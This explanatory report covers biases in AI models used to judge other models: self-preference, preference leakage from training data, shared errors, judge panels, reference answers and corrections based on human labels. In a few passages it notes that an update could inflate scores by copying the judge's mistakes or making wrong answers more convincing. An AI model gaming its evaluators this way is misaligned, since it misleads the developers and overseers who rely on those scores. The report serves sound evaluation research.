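| Model | Place given by the other judges | Place given by itself | Difference | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
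|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 1.73 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.65 | 1.43 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.61 | 5.88 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.03 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.47 | 3.82 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.03 | 6.71 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

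The last column, like the row measure, mixes bias with quality. Opus looks the most biased there. The two Qwen models also placed their own answers higher than other judges did, but they look only modestly biased because those answers were too weak to win often.

Raw scores can mislead even when judges score the same answers, because some judges are stricter than others. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet it ranked them far higher than the others did. Rankings avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

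Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the rubric also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 on 100 questions. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, ranging from 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on their length.

The study is less clear about same-family preference. Judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. If models also favour other models in their family, 1.22 slightly understates the bias, because one of the seven other judges always belongs to the same family as the model being judged.

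### Checking judges against an outside standard

Comparing judges on the same answer controls only for quality that all of them can detect. Suppose regulators recently withdrew a drug and only one of the eight models has that information. That model will write the right answer and then be the only judge to reward it. The column measure would count this as self-preference, although the judge was correct. Ansari and colleagues can't rule this out, because physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers.

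Pombal and colleagues used tests where a program can check the answer. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they turned 5,685 hidden checks into pass/fail criteria and asked 12 models whether programs would pass them. They measured self-preference by dividing how often a judge wrongly passes its own output on criteria it failed by how often the judge does the same for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

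The ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was highest for GPT-5, at about 20, even though 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. The ratio can be large even when both error rates are small. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 20.

GPT-5 also writes better programs than most of the other models, so its failures may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only cases of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to zero in the easiest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains some, but not all, of the apparent bias.

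On HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, the researchers compared each judge with a majority vote of five models from different families. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 too many. Judges were less consistent in favoring other models from their own family. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, about two points too low by the same measure.

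Self-preference also varied with the rubric's criteria. It was stronger on criteria that deduct points and on those about communication or emergency referrals, and weaker on those about following instructions. On a separate test of instruction-following, judges showed much less self-preference when they used rubrics than when they compared two answers directly.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people's ratings as the outside standard. Trained raters and nine language models scored 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The researchers then fitted the formula

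judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·(own answer) + λ_f·(same family)

Here S is the people's score, δ_j is the judge's leniency, and β_j is how closely the judge follows people's scores. The last two terms apply only to answers from the judge itself and from related models. The full formula also allows for differences between the six qualities. Suppose people give a score of 0.50 to both an answer from the judge and one from an unrelated model. If β_j is 0.8, γ_j is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the unrelated model's answer 0.40.

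Self-preference is common but not universal among judging models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no same-family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. Most of that negative bias came from faithfulness ratings, where people saw little difference between models but the Llama judges gave unusually low scores, especially to their own answers. Pombal and colleagues later found a similar pattern in two Llama 4 models, which were less likely to excuse their own failures on HealthBench than those of unrelated models.

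If people's ratings are noisy, the formula doesn't fully adjust for quality, and some of a strong model's real advantage can show up as bias. This might have inflated the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the results were similar when ratings from unrelated language models were used instead.

### Errors that look like bias

A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often mistook this inability for self-preference. Suppose a judge gets a mathematics problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer half the time. Researchers who count every such choice as bias will conclude that the judge strongly prefers its own answers.

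Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra votes the judge gives its own answer count as self-preference. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of beating better ones, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the chance was 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

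The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that researchers have often looked for it in the wrong models.

Chen and colleagues found that smaller judges were more biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B differed from the unrelated judges by 41.7 points, and the 14B version by 2.1 points. If the small model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time, a judge choosing at random would give them 50% and appear biased by 42 points. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to data from that study, the pattern reversed. The excess was about zero for the 0.5B model, 9.2 points for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B model.

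This objection could also apply to the column measure, because a model may be unusually bad at judging the questions it answers badly. But it is unlikely to explain most of the medical results, because the weakest model had the smallest bias there, while Sol and Terra, whose answers ranked in the top half, had the largest.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models respond unacceptably to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the responses, and all three also take the test. When the researchers recalculated the results with each judge alone, they at first saw no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own families. Comparisons between the models came out much the same under each judge except Gemini, which was the least stable and agreed least with people.

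Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did find a modest bias after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. They estimated that sharing a family with the judge cut a model's odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 30%, which would lower a failure rate of 32% to about 25%. The simple comparison had missed this effect because the differences between models were much larger.

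### When the bias changes a ranking

A related judge can reverse the order of two models if it favors the weaker one by more than the real gap between them. The table compares the estimated biases with actual gaps.

| Study | Estimated bias | Gaps between models |
|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | 6.7 percentage points | Median of 1.09 points between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard |
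| Ansari and colleagues | 1.22 positions on average | 1.48 positions between first and second, 1.25 between second and sixth |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | About 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.02 would be a typical gap between two top models |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | From 32% to 25% in a typical failure rate | Failure rates from 2.3% to 58.0%, with three models between 31.9% and 33.6% |

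The first row compares two different kinds of score, so it indicates only the rough size of the bias. Still, the table shows fairly clearly that these biases are large enough to reorder neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard, but usually too small to make a weak model look strong. For example, a Qwen judge moved its own medical answers up by less than one place, which left them near the bottom.

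Even a clear lead can disappear when there is only one judge. The full medical panel ranked Opus 5 first, with an average place of 1.89 to Terra's 3.37. But Terra would have come first if it had been the only judge, because it gave its own answers an average place of 1.43. No other model can have averaged better than 1.57 in Terra's rankings, since two answers can't share a place and any two models' average places must therefore add up to at least 3.

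A single judge can decide first place even on a panel of three. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 178 real requests from users of a scientific assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04 out of 10, but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. The third judge must have scored Sol above Opus by more than the other two combined scored Opus above Sol. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat first place as unresolved.

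The bias can also distort a comparison between two releases of one model. Suppose an unbiased judge would give the old release 60 points and the new one 63, but the judge used adds 4.6 points to its own score and 1 point to a related model's. If the old release is the judge, it scores itself 64.6 and the new release 64, so the improvement looks like a decline. If the new release is the judge, it scores the old release 61 and itself 67.6, so the 3-point gain looks like 6.6 points.

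A judge that favours both releases equally would not change the difference between their scores. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more often a judge preferred a related model than people did, then subtracted the corresponding excess for six unrelated judges. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points and the older Claude 3 Opus by 6.3. This bias would shift a comparison between those two models by only about one point, but each would gain much more against another company's model.

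## Separating the judge from the evaluated model

The obvious remedy for self-preference and same-family preference is a judge unrelated to the evaluated model. Designers can separate the judge from the model in several ways, but each leaves some errors in place.

| Form of separation | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another developer | Self-preference and same-family preference | Mistakes that models from different companies share |
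| Panel of judges from several developers | Part of each judge's own bias | Shared mistakes, and an advantage for companies with a judge on the panel |
| Judge held out from training | Gains from exploiting the training judge's particular weaknesses | Weaknesses that both judges have |
| Correct reference answers | Dependence on what the judge knows | Bias about style and anything else the reference doesn't settle |
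| Programmatic checks | The judge | Faulty checks, and qualities that no program can check |
| Human scoring | Errors peculiar to language models | High cost, disagreement between people and results that are hard to repeat |

Artificial Analysis combines several of these methods in its Intelligence Index. Programs score tests that carry 40% of the weight, and panels of models from three companies judge AA-Briefcase, which carries 15%. OpenAI models judge the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna judges GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together carry 30%, and GPT-6 Luna applies the rubric for FrontierCode 2.0, which carries 15%. The reliance on OpenAI judges for these tests matters less because the judge has the correct answers for AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and programmed tests provide part of the FrontierCode score.

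### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company prevents it from favouring the evaluated model because they belong to the same model family. But without an answer key, the judge will tend to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

One measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap is error consistency:

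k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each get 90% of questions right would match on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each option. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

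Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher marks. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all nine remained statistically significant. The data include some pairs from the same family, so same-family preference may explain some of the remaining correlation.

If similarity to the judge raises a model's score, an update could raise its score by replacing unusual mistakes with common ones. The judge would miss more of the model's errors, even though the model would be no more accurate.

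Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, choosing a judge from another company now gives less protection than it once did. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before, and the researchers did not establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

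### When the judge supplied the training data

A model can also be related to a judge from another company if the judge wrote some of the model's training examples. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the copies against each other. For each copy in a pair, the researchers averaged its win rates under its own teacher and under the rival copy's teacher, then calculated the percentage by which the win rate under its own teacher exceeded that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two copies' percentages. Like the column measure for same-family preference, it compares different judges' verdicts on the same answers.

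The table shows the scores for the copies trained by GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two copies are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
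| Same developer and same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer but an older series | 2.8% |

The copies trained by GPT-4o and Llama had a score of −0.1%, which is consistent with two explanations. Perhaps neither teacher favoured its own student, or perhaps the two teachers have similar preferences and favoured both students equally. In the second case, replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge would not remove the students' advantage over other models.

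Style accounts for much of the effect. In a later version of the experiment, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The training method also mattered, as the score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them.

The leakage grew with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no share below which it disappeared. It is also hard to detect by asking the judge, because the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the purpose did better, identifying which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

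A held-out judge, one the developer didn't use in training, therefore needs to be separate from the training examples as well as the reward. If the developer used it to write or select those examples, the model may already have learned its preferences. Even a judge with no such connection can share weaknesses with the one used in training, as happened with the models whose errors also fooled judges from other model families.

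### What a panel averages out

For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses one panel of models for rubric checks (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and another for side-by-side comparisons (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Only one member decides each verdict, which costs much less than running all three. This means the other two can't correct a mistaken verdict, but each judge's bias affects only a third of the verdicts.

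Suppose each of the panel's three judges adds six percentage points to the win rate of models from its own family. When a Claude model is compared with a GPT model, each gains six points in a third of the comparisons, and the two effects cancel. When the Claude model is compared with Kimi, whose developer has no judge on the panel, Claude gains two points overall. The panel cuts the bias by two thirds, but models from the companies with judges keep a small advantage over all others.

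Rubric checks need a further rule because some judges are stricter than others. Suppose two of the three judges would pass a borderline page on one check and the third would fail it. If the firm drew a judge at random for each model, two identical pages would get different verdicts 44% of the time. The firm avoids this by always assigning a given check to the same judge. This makes comparisons between models fairer, although every model's result on that check then depends on one judge's quirks.

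Other tests, such as Harvey LAB-AA, use all three judges on every answer. MLCR-AA, which the firm also runs outside the index, uses a majority vote. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three make the same mistake on 5% of answers and the rest of their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, even though each judge is still wrong 10% of the time. Adding more judges who share those mistakes could not bring the error rate below 5%.

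Judges can also disagree too much for a panel to give stable scores. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other, especially about cultural sensitivity. Replacing one panel member could change a model's score on such a criterion as much as updating the model does.

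Designers can mistake chance agreement for reliability if they look only at how often judges agree. If two judges each label 95% of responses "safe" at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa would be zero, because all of that agreement is due to chance.

### Reference answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and three people checked each one. Judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

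| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference improved its judging overall but worsened it on the questions it couldn't answer, a decline that the overall figure alone would not show. A better model is most likely to outperform on those same questions, so a judge without good references may be least reliable where an update has improved most.

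When the judges scored one answer at a time, the small Qwen 2.5 7B, given human-written references, agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o, which used its own answers as references (0.63 against 0.52). This result is less general than the paper's summary suggests, because GPT-4o was ahead when the judges compared pairs of answers (0.64 against 0.56).

The references given to a judge have to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judge's agreement with people was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Correctness mattered more than who wrote the reference, since GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed they were correct.

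Faulty references also occur in real benchmarks. In the mathematics and reasoning part of MT-Bench, a chatbot test, Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 supplied references were wrong or inconsistent. One listed the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. Teaching a model to calculate that area correctly could have lowered the model's score.

### Programs and people

A programmatic check needs no judge. On AutomationBench-AA, for example, the score can't depend on whether the agent's report sounds like GPT or Claude. But a program can check much more easily whether an email went to the right customer than whether it was tactful. A designer who used only programmatic checks would give no credit for an update that improved tact.

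People can assess tact, but they disagree too. Krumdick and colleagues gave their annotators the right answers, yet all three agreed on only 54% of cases. The researchers discarded another 13% as ambiguous.

Human scores are also hard to extend to later models. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-scored test of executive decisions, warns that a different group of experts would produce different numbers. As the original experts become unavailable, adding a new model increasingly means repeating the whole study. If one group scored last year's model and another scored this year's, a developer comparing the two may be measuring the change of experts rather than a change in the model.

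### How many human labels a judge can replace

A common compromise is to have a language model judge every answer and people check a random sample. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. On another 500, which people also check, the judge passes 84% and the people pass 90%. The judge's pass rate on the sample was six points too low, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 91%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever its cause, but it may save little human work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, even the best correction of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many answers the judge scores.

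Let b be the share of the model's answers that are right, and A the share that the judge scores correctly. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, each human label becomes worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. The theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, so each label is worth at most two.

Such a judge helps little because its rejections are poor evidence of an error. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes at least 100 mistakes in scoring them. Let T be the number of wrong answers the judge rejects and F the number of right answers it rejects. Its mistakes are the F right answers it rejects and the 100 − T wrong answers it accepts. Since F + (100 − T) is at least 100, F is at least as large as T. At least half of the answers the judge rejects are therefore right.

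Suppose the judge passes 810 of the 900 right answers and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. It has scored 87% of the answers correctly, but ρ² is only about 0.18, so each human label is as informative as 1.21 labels collected without a judge. People would have to check 824 answers to get the precision of 1,000 such labels. The best possible judge with an accuracy of 90% would reject all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Each human label would then count for 1.8, and people would have to check 556 answers.

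The theorem applies when both the true verdicts and the judge's are pass or fail, the human sample is random, and the method gives an unbiased estimate without prior assumptions about the judge's errors. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for one standard correction method.

The condition that A is no greater than b is the easiest to avoid. It describes tasks where judging is about as hard as answering, but checking one rubric criterion may be much easier than writing the whole answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four. But in the paper's experiments with pass/fail verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench, a label was worth more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

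*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that a cheap judge corrected for its preference for wordy answers can cost far less than a leading model. It uses 40 trusted labels, at a one-off cost of $0.14, to decide whether to apply the correction. But the correction makes the judge less accurate if the wordier answers really are better, so the designer has to check again when the tasks change.

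### Keeping or replacing a judge

Using the same judge for years keeps scores comparable, but the evaluated models may become more capable than the judge. Artificial Analysis still scores HealthBench with GPT-4.1, while a newer version of the benchmark for health professionals uses GPT-5.4. The physicians' criteria give GPT-4.1 much of the information it needs to grade responses, so its age may matter less than it would for a judge that has to work out the right answer itself.

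In the worst case, an outdated judge reverses the ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a designer uses its answers as the key. An old release gets those 80 right, plus five of the 20 that the judge gets wrong. A new release gets the same 80 right, plus 15 of the 20. True accuracy has risen from 85% to 95%, but agreement with the judge has fallen from 95% to 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when the evaluated models correctly answer every question that the judge does, and more. Real models rarely meet this condition exactly, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B to rank the ten best models on MMLU, the order changed considerably.

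Replacing the judge can change the scores of models that haven't changed. In the August revision of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced three judges, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had each judged one test. It chose GPT-5.6 Luna to replace them because of its strong agreement with people. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's six-point lead over its predecessor in September. An update to a banking test in the same release may explain part of Muse Spark's gain.

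Using one judge, Luna, for all three tests makes the scoring more uniform, but a weakness in Luna now affects all three. Previously, each judge's weaknesses affected only one test.

Designers can largely avoid the dilemma by saving models' answers and having the new judge score the old ones too. Suppose an old release scored 60 under the old judge and a new release scores 64 under the new one. If the new judge gives the old release's saved answers 63, only one point of the apparent four-point gain comes from the model. Reporting both judges' scores for both releases would also show whether the gain depends on the judge.

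*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicts that absolute scores will fluctuate more than pairwise comparisons when the judge changes. This is plausible because a stricter judge lowers both models' scores but may still prefer the same answer. The problem also affects models trained specifically to judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that such judges can be smaller and less prone to common biases than general models, but treat their shelf life as a separate property to test.

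Two organisations can also use different judges at the same time. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, judges it with Gemini 3.5 Flash and gives the evaluated models the original PDF files. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna and gives the models extracted text and page images. It warns that the two sets of scores aren't comparable, so a developer couldn't show progress by comparing a new score from one with an old score from the other.

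### What to disclose about the judge

To assess a claimed gain, a reader needs to know:

- which judge scored each release, including its version, reasoning setting, prompt and rubric;
- whether that judge or a related model wrote, selected or scored any of the evaluated model's training data;
- whether the judge had reference answers or source documents, and who checked the references;
- how often the judge passed wrong answers and failed right ones, separately for each release;
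- what each judge's results were, if there was a panel.

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), which tests assistants that serve groups of people, is a good example of how to report a judge's agreement with people. Three people checked 180 responses against the rubric. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the majority on 89.3% of verdicts, while pairs of people agreed on 89.8%. The paper also reports that the judge's mean score was 0.13 below the mean based on the human majority, and that the judge and each person ranked the three tested systems in the same order.

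An agreement figure applies only to the rubric under which it was measured. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a judge agreed with the author on 28 of 30 verdicts under an early rubric. The author then added a category for answers that include an extra claim. Under the new rubric, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the author on 20 of 30 verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22. The samples are small, but most of the disagreements involved the new category, so the earlier figure would have misrepresented the final scores.

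The two error rates also have to come from the release in question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that most evaluations treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, and it builds both rates into its estimates instead. If a judge passes a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, the true score is

(observed score − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example, t is 0.9, f is 0.4 and the observed score is 85%, so the formula gives the correct accuracy of 90%. Suppose an update makes the model's wrong answers more convincing, raising f to 0.6, but doesn't make any more of its answers right. The observed score rises to 87%. Correcting that score with the old error rates would increase the false gain from two points to four, because the formula would give 94%.
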